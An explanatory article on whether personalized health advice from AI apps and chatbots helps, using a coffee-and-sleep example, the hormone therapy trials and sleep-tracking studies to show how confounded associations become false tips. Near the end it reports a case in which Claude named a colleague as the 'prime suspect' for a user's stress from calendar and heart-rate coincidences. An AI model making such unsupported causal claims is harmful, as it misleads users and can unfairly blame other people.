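# How People Act on Personalized Health and Lifestyle Advice from AI, and Whether It Helps

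## From a pattern in data to a personal recommendation

Personalized health advice from AI is guidance on sleep, exercise, food and other habits that software tailors to one user. The software draws on movement and heart rate data from a wristband, meals logged on a phone, questionnaire answers and sometimes a medical file. Unlike a leaflet, which gives every reader the same advice, it can refer to the user's own bedtime or the run they missed on Tuesday.

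Nearly all of these records are observational data, meaning they show what people did and what happened to them, without anyone assigning the behaviour, such as which nights to stay up late. Advice helps only if it changes what the person does and that change improves their health, and a log of past habits alone is not enough to establish either.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose a user wears a tracker for 100 nights and taps a button whenever she drinks coffee late in the day. An accelerometer, a chip that registers movement, lets the software estimate when she fell asleep and woke. Each night becomes a row in a table, with hours of sleep in one column and whether she had late coffee in another. The software calculates that she averages 6.5 hours of sleep on nights with late coffee and about 7.2 hours on nights without it, a gap of about 44 minutes. It then turns the gap into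 a message on her phone, such as "Skip late coffee and you'll sleep 44 minutes longer." The message can come from a fixed template or from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Everything up to the last step is correct. The gap is a fact about nights that have already happened, but the sentence is a prediction about what will happen if she changes her habits. In this example the prediction is false, because late coffee has no effect on her sleep at all. Stress does, as sorting the same 100 nights by stress makes plain:

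| | Nights with late coffee | Average sleep | Nights without | Average sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful (40) | 30 | 6.0 hours | 10 | 6.0 hours |
| Calm (60) | 15 | 7.5 hours | 45 | 7.5 hours |
| All (100) | 45 | 6.5 hours | 55 | 7.2 hours |

She sleeps 6.0 hours on stressful nights and 7.5 hours on calm nights, with or without coffee. The gap between coffee nights and other nights appears only in the bottom row, which combines stressful and calm nights. Two thirds of her coffee nights are stressful (30 of 45), compared with 18% of the others (10 of 55), a difference of 48.5 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the 1.5 hours of sleep she loses on a stressful night gives 0.73 hours, or 44 minutes, which is the whole gap.

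Epidemiologists call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences both a behaviour and an outcome, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. Collecting more nights of data doesn't remove it. After 1,000 nights in the same proportions, the gap would still be 44 minutes, but it would look more statistically certain.

A record of stress would help, since the software could then make the comparison within each row of the table. But a tracker has at best a stand-in for stress. Apple (2026), announcing its newest watches, described heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats, as a key indicator of stress and recovery. Suppose such a stand-in mislabels one night in five. Coffee would still seem to cause a loss of 38 minutes on nights labeled stressful and 25 minutes on nights labeled calm. The average, weighted by the number of nights,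 is about 31 minutes, compared with 44 before the adjustment. So an app can adjust for stress and still give her the wrong advice.

### Backwards causes and missing nights

Besides confounding, a log can mislead because of reverse causation, in which the outcome, or early illness, causes the behaviour. Suppose the user's phone also records screen time. If she picks up the phone on nights when she can't sleep, the log will show late screen use alongside short sleep. Reverse causation from illness matters more for long-term advice. Someone with an undiagnosed disease may tire easily and walk less, so a low step count can precede the diagnosis without having contributed to the disease.

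Selection bias arises when the things under study also affect which people or days get into the data. In the coffee example, suppose the user fills in her log only if she drank late coffee or slept badly. The 45 calm nights without coffee are then missing from the data. The log has 45 coffee nights averaging 6.5 hours of sleep and 10 coffee-free nights averaging 6.0, so late coffee now appears to *add* half an hour of sleep. Selection bias can also arise across people, since those who buy a fitness watch and keep wearing it may differ from those who don't in health, money and motivation.

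Confounded advice is a recommendation that treats an association as an effect when the association is distorted by confounding, reverse causation or selection. People can't spot it from the wording, because its numbers can be as exact as those in good advice.

The most dependable remedy is to take the choice of behaviour away from the person and leave it to chance. If the user tossed a coin each evening to decide about coffee, roughly 40% of her coffee nights would be stressful and roughly 40% of her coffee-free nights too. Both kinds would average about 6.9 hours, and the gap would be gone without anyone having measured stress, or even thought of it. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) applies this idea, usually across many people: it assigns them to conditions by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to the conditions. (A micro-randomized trial instead randomizes each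 person many times, at each moment when a prompt could go out.)

### Two effects, and how each can fail alone

Suppose the user believes the message and gives up late coffee for good. She goes from 45 coffee nights in 100 to none, so the effect of the advice on behaviour (how much a recommendation changes what people do, compared with not giving it) is as large as it could be. But she still sleeps 6.9 hours on average, so the effect of the behaviour on health (how much the changed behaviour alters a health outcome) is zero.

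The opposite failure, in which the advice is correct but the user doesn't follow it, is at least as easy to imagine. For example, an app might suggest a daily walk that would do the user good, but she swipes the message away, as she did the day before.

If advice acts only through the behaviour it recommends, its benefit is roughly its effect on that behaviour multiplied by the behaviour's effect on the outcome. For example, a different user might really lose 20 minutes of sleep after each late coffee. If a message persuades her to skip 9 of her usual 45 late coffees over 100 nights, she gains 180 minutes of sleep, which is less than two minutes a night. Advice can therefore be correct and change behaviour but still have very little benefit. If the recommended habit is harmful, a more persuasive app does more harm.

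Adherence, the extent to which people do what the advice says, is easy to confuse with the effect of the advice on behaviour. If the first user skips late coffee on 60 of the 100 nights after the message, her adherence is 60%. But she was already skipping it on 55 nights in 100 before the message, so the message can account for at most five of the 60. Researchers may measure adherence or rely on what people report, and people who know what they were supposed to do have a reason to report that they did it.

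People may also follow advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. The coffee drinker might remember that her coffee nights were mostly the nights before deadlines, which the software doesn't know, but not if she accepts the 44-minute figure without thinking about it. Automation bias raises adherence to both good and bad advice, so high adherence alone isn't evidence that an app is working.

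A trial that randomly assigns coffee tests whether coffee affects sleep, while one that randomly assigns a message about coffee tests whether the message changes how much coffee people drink and, if the researchers also measure sleep, whether it changes how they sleep. If a trial of a message finds no change in sleep, the researchers need to have measured coffee drinking to know whether people drank the same amount as before or changed how much they drank without any effect on their sleep. A personal message may work better than no message just because it serves as a reminder, so testing whether personalization helps requires comparing it with a generic tip.

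### What people can use in late 2026

Google sells its version as a coach. A public preview opened in October 2025 to Fitbit subscribers in the United States. According to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*, those who opted in had to consent to share their Fitbit data in return for personalized insights and adaptive plans. Google (2026) later put the number of users who gave feedback on the preview at more than 500,000. In May 2026 the coach left preview and the Fitbit app became Google Health, which brings together data from wearables, Apple Health and medical records. The price in Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026) is $9.99 a month or $99 a year. The coach runs on Gemini, Google's LLM, and its functions, as listed in Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026), include adaptive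 fitness plans and logging by conversation. (Separate research at Google simulates how a person's health might develop under different habits.)

OpenAI instead added health data to a chatbot that people were already consulting. In January, it announced a separate health space and gave a limited group access (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). More than 70% of that group's health conversations still took place outside the space, so the July version lets ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). That version began reaching US adults the same month on the web and iPhones, including free users. An Android version followed in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026). OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, though most of those questions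 may not involve connected data.

In one of OpenAI's illustrations, the user has missed a workout, and ChatGPT uses their activity data to suggest walking briskly for 25 minutes that evening, once they have had dinner. This is a safer kind of personalization than the coffee message because evidence about people in general supports walking, and the user's log only helps decide when and how much. In the coffee message, the claim about cause and effect comes from the log itself. But OpenAI also invites users to explore how their sleep, activity and workouts relate to their routine, and a confounded average can be mistaken for an answer to that kind of question. The announcement does not describe any method for telling an association from an effect.

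OpenAI tested the answers using realistic scenarios and scoring guides that hundreds of physicians helped write. These covered accuracy, safety, communication and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. Those are sensible things to check, but they are all properties of the text, so even a perfect score would not show whether anyone took the recommended walk or became fitter as a result.

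Apple's most direct advice is a readiness score for its newest watches, announced in September 2026. The watch combines recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score into a number from 0 to 10, and adds one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It. Apple developed the algorithm with its own exercise scientists and physicians, using data from its Heart and Movement Study. The announcement cites a study of more than 1,000 people on how accurately the watch measures heart rate, but no comparable result on whether people who follow the recommendations get in better shape.

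Apple plans to redesign its Health app to include personal recommendations, such as a better wind-down routine after several late nights, and a "Health Age" that compares a user's measurements with their actual age. It promised the redesign for later in 2026. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026) reports that Apple pulled the redesign from one iPhone update before launch and restored it in the test version of the next. In late November, Espósito's *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (2026) still listed it as coming.

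Public complaints have centred on Google's coach, and so far they are anecdotes. Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, quotes a Reddit user who found its long messages "obvious, outdated or just not useful", and cites reviewers who caught it contradicting its own observations. Blake (2026), in *The coach suggested I ditch my dog*, describes a user who said the coach advised getting rid of a dog. In October, Google released fixes, including to the coach's memory and communication, but some users remained unhappy. The complaints don't show how common bad advice is, and they are subject to selection bias too, since people with a grievance or a funny story are more likely to post than people who got reasonable advice. They are also weak evidence about behaviour, though a message its reader finds useless probably won't change what that reader does.

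### Whether anyone has to test it first

In the United States, the question falls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a medical device, provided the software is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's current interpretation of the rules, *General Wellness* (2026), dates from 6 January 2026 and replaces a 2019 version. That same week, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit its regulation of wearables and healthy-lifestyle software, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*.

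The guidance covers low-risk products that are only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products count as devices or, if they do, whether they meet the requirements for review before sale. Claims about sleep, fitness, weight, stress and the flow of "qi" energy all count as general wellness claims. "Low risk" refers mainly to physical hazards. The product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without specific controls. The FDA acknowledges in one example that software for recording exercise may be inaccurate, but still classes it as low risk.

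A company can even say that its product promotes habits which "may help to reduce the risk of" a disease such as type 2 diabetes, if the link between those habits and the disease is generally accepted. The guidance does not require the product to change anyone's behaviour.

The limits are stricter for sensor readings. If a wristband displays blood pressure or any other value that resembles a clinical one, the value needs validation, which can come from the manufacturer's own tests. Products that estimate such values lose their wellness status if they give treatment guidance or prompt a specific medical action. Functions that interpret lab results or medical records are therefore closer to the boundary of wellness status than bedtime tips are.

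In practice, then, a company doesn't have to show the FDA a trial before selling ordinary sleep and exercise advice. This is an inference, because the guidance, which isn't binding on the agency or anyone else, never mentions trials. But it follows fairly directly from the FDA's decision not to check these products against the rules on review before sale. The FDA also warns that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. The message about late coffee would very probably be covered, because it concerns sleep, names no disease and comes from a wristband.

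## Hormone therapy: when an association became advice to millions

Hormone therapy is a well-documented case of people acting on misleading observational findings, though it did not involve AI. In the decades before 2002, many doctors advised women past menopause to take estrogen, partly because they believed it would protect against heart disease, and millions of women did. Then a randomized trial found that the most common combination of hormones did not prevent heart disease and probably increased the risk slightly.

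Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen that the body stops making at menopause. It relieves hot flashes and night sweats and slows bone loss. Estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining, so women who still have a uterus usually take it with a second hormone, a progestin.

### What the nurses' records showed

The most influential evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort study. Researchers in such a study follow a group of people for years and compare those with different habits. The study began in 1976, when 121,700 nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use, and a new questionnaire followed every two years. In 1985 the researchers reported that heart attacks were a third as common among nurses on estrogen as among those who had never used it. Taubes, in the *New York Times* in 2007, described this finding as the basis of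 medical thinking for the next 17 years.

*A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) covered 70,533 postmenopausal women, who had 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. Current hormone users had 0.54 times the coronary risk of women of the same age who had never used hormones. Users tended to be leaner and to smoke less. Adjusting for such differences raised the figure to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. The main adjusted figure for estrogen combined with a progestin was also 0.64. Most of the apparent benefit therefore remained after adjustment for nearly everything the researchers could measure. But the paper also reported 45% more strokes among women on the combination, and little difference from women who had never used hormones when heart disease and stroke were counted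 together.

Other cohort studies also found less heart disease among women who took hormones. A 1998 analysis that pooled them put the relative risk at 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for the combination, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. US hormone prescriptions had risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that more than one in four American women took hormones in the 1990s, on the assumption that they would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as treat menopause. Many would have taken them for hot flashes anyway, but nobody knows how many. In *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, Ray (2003) thought it likely that the cohort findings had led millions of women to use hormones to protect their hearts.

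### What the trial found

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme, tested the belief in a randomized trial. Between 1993 and 1998, its 40 clinics enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. The trial randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to an identical-looking placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years, but in May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping. The increase in breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall results indicated more harm than benefit.

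*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson, Prentice and colleagues, 2002) reported the results below. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so 1.29 means the rate was 29% higher in the hormone group. The interval beside each ratio is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

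| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Cases per 10,000 women a year, hormones | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 10 | 16 | −6 |
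| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Any of these, womb cancer or death from another cause | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | 170 | 151 | +19 |

Total deaths did not differ between the groups. The evidence that hormones harm the heart is only moderately strong, because the interval adjusted for the trial's repeated checks runs from 0.85 to 1.97, a range that includes no effect. The final analysis put the ratio at 1.24. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large benefit that the cohorts had suggested.

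In the hormone group, 42% of women stopped taking their tablets at some point, as did 38% in the placebo group, which probably diluted the effects. When Rossouw and colleagues stopped counting events six months after a woman gave up her tablets, the coronary hazard ratio rose to 1.51. That figure is less reliable, because women who keep taking their tablets can differ from those who stop.

In a sample of the women, the hormones lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 12.7% and raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 7.3% relative to placebo. An adviser who tracked only cholesterol would have concluded that the treatment was working.

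After the first results came out, prescriptions plummeted among women of all ages, according to OPB, and the FDA put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all estrogen drugs. By the FDA's figures, the US has 41 million women aged 45 to 64, but by 2020 only about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription. Prescriptions also fell among women who wanted relief from hot flashes, although the trial was not designed to weigh the risks and benefits of short-term treatment for symptoms.

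### Why the two kinds of study disagreed

The first explanation considered was confounding. Women chose whether to take hormones, and those who did may already have been healthier, richer or more careful about their health. Ray cites a pooled analysis in which hormones did not protect against nonfatal coronary disease in the better studies that had adjusted for education and social class. The Nurses' Health Study did not adjust for income, though its participants shared a profession. Unrecorded habits can also matter a great deal. In several drug trials, people who took their placebo faithfully had a 30 to 60% lower risk of dying from cardiovascular disease than people who took it less reliably. The placebo can't have caused that difference, so it must come from other ways in which people who follow instructions differ from those who don't.

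Many women in the cohorts had also been taking hormones for years before the researchers began to follow them. If hormones cause heart attacks mainly in the first year, the long-term users will not include women who had one in that year and then died or stopped treatment.

Ray shows how large this distortion can be with an invented example. Each year, 4 in every 1,000 non-users develop coronary disease. Among users, the rate is 10 in 1,000 during the first year and 2 in 1,000 each year after that. Over a four-year study, 4,000 women start hormones, 1,000 at the beginning of each year. They accumulate 10,000 years of use and have 52 cases, a rate of 5.2 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate for non-users. But the study also includes 10,000 women who were already past their first year of use when it began. They contribute 40,000 years of use and 80 cases, which lowers the combined rate to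 2.6 per 1,000. Hormones then seem to protect the heart, even though the example contains no confounding by health or income.

The two-year gap between questionnaires made early harm even harder to detect among the nurses. If a woman reported no hormone use, started a few months later and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire, the analysis would count her heart attack among the non-users. This may be why Grodstein and colleagues found an especially low relative risk of coronary disease, 0.40, among women with less than a year of recorded use, the period when the trial suggests the danger is greatest. They warned that their data on the first months of use were weak.

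Age may also have mattered. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and only a third were in their fifties, whereas the nurses entered the analysis as they reached menopause. If estrogen helps healthy arteries but harms diseased ones, both results could be correct for the women studied.

### Analysing the cohort as if it were a trial

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data to see how much of the disagreement came from the analysis. They treated the cohort as a series of trials, one for each two-year period. In each, they divided the women who would have qualified for the WHI into those who started estrogen plus progestin in that period and those who did not. They then compared coronary disease in the two groups from then on, keeping each woman in her group even if she later stopped or started, as the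 WHI had done. A woman who did not start could also enter the next trial. The analysis included 34,575 nurses, and the researchers estimated from the records when each woman had begun treatment, so that heart attacks soon after starting were counted in the hormone group.

The apparent protection nearly disappeared. Over the whole follow-up the hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18), compared with 0.64 for combined therapy in the earlier analysis and 1.24 in the final WHI results, so the reanalysis closed a little over half the gap. Much of the rest may come from comparing different lengths of follow-up. For the first two years alone, the nurses' ratio was 1.42, and the WHI's counts for its first two years (79 coronary cases on hormones and 53 on placebo) also give a ratio of about 1.42. The direction of the result had reversed without any new patients, though the close match with the WHI is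 partly luck, since the nurses' interval runs from 0.92 to 2.20.

Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement. That leaves less for unmeasured confounding to explain, at least for heart disease, than Ray had supposed five years earlier. *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* (Prentice, 2008) describes similar work on the WHI's own observational cohort, whose members came from the same population as the trial's. The cohort's coronary results agreed closely with the trial's once the researchers allowed for time since starting hormones, but its stroke results were still too favourable, which suggests some remaining bias.

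Prentice, who had helped write the 2002 trial report, welcomed the reanalysis but pointed out that without a trial to compare it with, it would have been hard to judge whether it had worked. He also doubted that anyone would have discovered the early coronary harm without the trial. His doubt seems fair, because Hernán and colleagues already knew the WHI result, and researchers without such a result must choose among several defensible analyses.

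### Younger women and the 2025 label change

The reanalysis also gave some support to the idea that timing matters. Among nurses within ten years of menopause, the ratio was 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14), and among the others it was 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48). Both results are consistent with no effect, and the difference between them could be due to chance. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* (Hodis, 2008) argued that the trials had mainly shown the risks of starting late, after age 60 or more than ten years past menopause.

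The trial evidence for younger women is suggestive but thin. Rossouw and colleagues found no sign that the combination's effect on heart disease varied with age. A parallel WHI trial gave estrogen alone to women without a uterus and found almost no effect on coronary disease overall (0.95). In *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, Roehm (2015) calculated that among women aged 50 to 59 there was one fewer heart attack over 13 years for every 76 assigned to estrogen, but warned that a subgroup result is not enough to support prevention guidelines. Newer products may also differ from the tablets of the 1990s. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2024), a Swedish study that also analysed a cohort as a series of trials, found no clear increase in cardiovascular disease with combined tablets or patches, but did find an increase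 with tibolone, a synthetic hormone.

In November 2025 the FDA moved to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone products. According to Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025), the new advice is to start whole-body treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The boxed warning about womb cancer stays on whole-body products that contain estrogen alone. Manson, a co-author of the nurses' paper who served on the WHI's steering committee, told reporters that the old warning "scares everyone away" and hoped that its removal would draw attention to how the findings differ by age and health. Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that other doctors worried the FDA had followed a flawed process.

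The label change is narrower than some headlines implied. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remained elsewhere on the label when the FDA approved new labels for three more patches in October 2026 (EconoTimes (2026), *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*). Demand has still risen, and by September the FDA was working with manufacturers to increase supply (Miller (2026), *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action*).

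An average result can mislead a woman of 52 if most of the women studied were over 60, so she has good reason to want advice that fits her. But even a trial of more than 16,000 women left doubt about whether women in their fifties respond differently from older women. Personalized advice requires finer distinctions than age group, usually with much less evidence.

### A small risk multiplied by millions

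An increase of 19 serious events per 10,000 women a year is almost impossible for an individual doctor to notice. A doctor with 500 patients like those in the trial would expect seven or eight such events a year without the hormones and eight or nine with them. About 6 million American women were taking this combination when the trial began, according to Prentice. If they had all faced the trial's average risk, about 11,400 more of them would have had a serious event each year. Coronary disease, counted separately, would have accounted for about 4,200. The true number was probably lower if many users were younger than the women in the trial. Only part of it would be due to the advice about heart disease, since some women wanted the pills for other reasons.

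No one appears to have made a comparable measurement of harm from AI coaches' advice based on confounded associations, but this lack of evidence does not show whether the advice is safe. Most suggestions about sleep or exercise are surely milder than a hormone tablet, but milder harms are harder to detect. If 10 million people followed a tip that raised their yearly risk of heart disease from 30 in 10,000 to 31, it would cause 1,000 additional cases a year. A trial would need nearly 5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase within a year.

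## Sleep advice drawn from one person's own log

Even a trial of 16,000 women can't show how any one of them would respond, so some systems look for patterns in a single user's sleep log and turn them into tips. But these logs are usually short and contain only observational data.

### How SleepCoacher chose its tips

*SleepCoacher* (Daskalova, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that gave people such tips and then asked them to test the advice. A phone on the user's bed records movement and noise overnight. In the morning, the user rates how refreshed she feels, from one to five stars, and can add tags such as #latecaffeine or #stress. The software tracks three outcomes: the rating, how long she took to fall asleep and how often she woke per hour.

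SleepCoacher then calculates the correlation between each behaviour and each outcome. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning that they don't. SleepCoacher picks the strongest correlation and looks it up in a library of templates covering 114 possible correlations. Sleep clinicians edited and ranked the templates. If a user wakes more on noisy nights, for instance, she gets a text message suggesting earplugs or white noise. The designers wanted tips that were measurable, easy to follow and supported by earlier research, in that order of importance. Research support came last because they were looking for individual responses that might differ from the literature.

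The first tip came after only five or six nights. In the paper's example, on the fifth day the software finds a correlation of 0.7 between bedtime and time to fall asleep. Over five nights, two unrelated measurements will show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 19% of the time, so a program that searches dozens of pairs for the strongest correlation will nearly always find one like this by chance.

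A tip based on a coincidence does limited harm, because anything drawn from the clinicians' library is still ordinary sleep advice. But the advice doesn't always suit the person. One user who got the earplug message replied that they were hearing impaired and already took out their hearing aids at night.

### What happened to the students who followed them

In the first of two studies, 22 undergraduates provided usable data over 28 nights. Each received three tips, and they reported following 32 of the 66. The outcome that the tip targeted improved in 16 of those 32 cases, which is no better than chance.

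The second study lasted 42 nights and had 17 participants with usable data, who each tested two tips for three weeks per tip. For each tip, they slept as usual for five nights, followed the tip for five, stopped for five and followed it again for five, with one spare night placed at random. This time the researchers used only tips for which they could check in the data whether participants had followed them. The target outcome improved in 22 of 34 cases. If the tips had no effect, about 17 would improve by chance, and 22 or more would improve about 6% of the time.

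Daskalova and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required at least a medium-sized effect and a confidence interval on the side of improvement. They calculated the effect size by dividing the difference between nights with and without the tip by the variation among nights.

| Adherence to the schedule | Cases | Improved | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 7 | 7 | 2 |
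| 60–80% | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Below 60% | 18 | 9 | not reported |

The researchers concluded that sleep improves as adherence increases. But people who follow instructions can differ from those who don't, as they did among placebo takers in the drug trials. Students said busy schedules and heavy workloads kept them from following the tips, and a deadline can also make a student sleep worse.

At the end of each test, SleepCoacher sent the user a verdict, such as that a consistent bedtime "helps you fall asleep 23% faster". The verdict depended on whether the average had improved, even if the change wasn't statistically significant. Of the 13 improved cases with adherence above 60%, only two were statistically significant, so most of those users probably received a causal claim that their data didn't support. Their own impressions would not have corrected it, because when participants judged whether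 34 tips had helped, their answers matched the measurements for only 17.

### A commercial journal with 300 behaviours

WHOOP, which sells a wearable tracker, offers its customers a similar search. Its journal lets them log more than 300 behaviours, including late meals, ice baths and melatonin. According to WHOOP, the software analyses how these correlate with changes in Recovery, a daily score, and displays the results under the heading "Impacts". A behaviour qualifies after five "yes" and five "no" entries within 90 days. The company's AI also points out patterns the user hasn't asked about.

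In *Behavior Insights*, an article on the company's site, Rothenberg accurately describes behaviours as "associated with" changes in Recovery. But the headline is about which habits "help or hurt" it, which is a causal claim. Rothenberg warns that a result may reflect several factors at once, "which is why consistency over time matters". However, more entries don't remove confounding, as the coffee example showed.

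Five days with a behaviour and five without it are also very little data. Suppose a user's Recovery score, out of 100, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two five-day averages then has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a 10-point benefit from melatonin could easily be luck. WHOOP's two articles give no margin of error and no correction for the number of behaviours compared.

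### Why a log produces false tips

The more pairs the software compares, the more false findings it is likely to report. If someone tracks 50 behaviours and 10 outcomes, there are 500 pairs to compare. If none of them are related, and the software reports every result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, it will report about 25 false findings. WHOOP's *A guide to self experimentation* advises tracking no more than 10 behaviours at a time. This helps, but with one outcome and 10 unrelated behaviours, the chance of at least one false finding is still about 40% if the comparisons are independent. The software could be set to require much stronger evidence for each pair, but then a few weeks of data would rarely reveal a real but modest effect.

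Successive days also resemble each other. A week of bad sleep during a student's exams provides less information than seven unrelated bad nights. If the correlation between one night's sleep and the next is 0.5, and it fades steadily over later nights, then 60 nights provide only as much information about her average sleep as 20 independent ones. When relating sleep to a habit, the loss of information depends on how strongly each is correlated from day to day. If the habit follows the same pattern as sleep, the 60 nights are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. A program that treats all 60 as independent will produce false findings about 13% of the time instead of 5%, which raises the 25 false findings to roughly 65.

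People also choose what to do in response to how they feel, which can produce reverse causation. Someone who takes melatonin only when she expects a bad night will have a log in which melatonin precedes bad nights, with no record of why she took it.

The same problem can distort an evaluation of the advice. *Personalised recommendations of sleep behaviour with neural networks using sleep diaries* (2022) describes a recommender built from the diaries of people using Sleepio, an insomnia programme. Its developers estimated its effectiveness by comparing users by how many recommendations they ignored. Users who followed every recommendation reported the best sleep, but people may find it easier to behave as recommended when they are already sleeping well.

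All of these problems could arise in a case from Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026). An engineer in India combined his calendar with his heart rate data and asked Anthropic's Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". With enough colleagues, meetings with one of them will coincide with a fast heart rate by chance, especially if most of the meetings took place in a few tense weeks. The engineer may also call that colleague in when something has already gone wrong.

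### Letting a coin decide

An N-of-1 trial is a randomized trial with one participant. The person does something on some nights and not on others, in a random order, so her mood or workload can't determine which nights she does it.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether earplugs help her sleep. She divides 20 nights into 10 pairs of neighbouring nights and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to wear the earplugs on the first night or the second. Because the nights are paired, a bad week affects both options about equally. For each pair, she subtracts her minutes of sleep without earplugs from her minutes with them. The results are +35, −10, +20, +45, −25, +30, +5, −15, +40 and +25.

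On average she slept 15 minutes longer with earplugs. The differences have a standard deviation of about 25 minutes. Dividing by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 7.8 minutes, and the 95% interval runs from 3 minutes less sleep to 33 minutes more.

The coin tosses allow a second check. If earplugs made no difference, she would have slept the same each night with or without them, and a different toss would only have switched the sign of that pair's result. Of the 1,024 ways ten tosses can fall, 104 (about 10%) give an average difference of at least 15 minutes in either direction, so luck is still a plausible explanation. If later pairs varied as much as these, she would need about 26 pairs, or 52 nights, to narrow the margin of error to 10 minutes. But earplugs are cheap and the trial showed little sign of harm, so she could reasonably keep wearing them in the meantime.

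A simple before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) includes a sample message for a user whose time awake during the night had recently risen from about 48 minutes to 61. The message suggests having caffeine earlier, "if relevant", and keeping the change if sleep improves over several nights. But periods of poor sleep often end on their own, so advice given during one will tend to look effective whether or not it helped.

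### When a one-person trial fails

The method suits behaviours whose effects appear and fade quickly. *SleepBandits* (Daskalova, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), a successor to SleepCoacher, offered 26 experiments, such as using earplugs or drinking chamomile tea, chosen for their same-night effects. Exercise can take weeks to improve fitness, and alternating habits from night to night cannot show what prevents a heart attack.

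Effects can also carry over from one night to the next. If the woman sleeps badly without earplugs, her tiredness may help her sleep the next night, when she is wearing them, and make the earplugs seem more effective than they are. Using longer blocks and leaving the first few nights of each out of the analysis reduces this problem but makes the trial longer. The trial also can't be blinded, because she knows whether she is wearing earplugs, and her expectations can influence her morning rating and perhaps her sleep too.

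Most people give up before their experiment produces a result. The SleepBandits app chose each night's condition at random, favouring whichever had worked better so far. Among 365 active users, 7% of those who had to complete five nights in each condition reached a result. When the app required two nights in each, 17% did, but comparing two nights with two others provides very weak evidence. In QuantifyMe, an earlier system with a stricter six-week schedule, one participant in 13 completed an experiment.

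Users who continue may still not follow the app's random assignments. SleepBandits grouped nights by what people reported doing, which can bring back the original bias because the woman might take her earplugs out when she can't sleep. Grouping nights by what the app told her to do preserves the randomization but makes the effect look smaller. If she wears earplugs on 70% of the nights the app tells her to and on 10% of the others, a true benefit of 15 minutes will appear as 9. Daskalova and colleagues suggest showing users both results.

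### Whether language models separate association from cause

People ask LLMs causal questions about their own data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of what users want from such an agent, gives the example "How did my steps impact my resting heart rate in the past month?"

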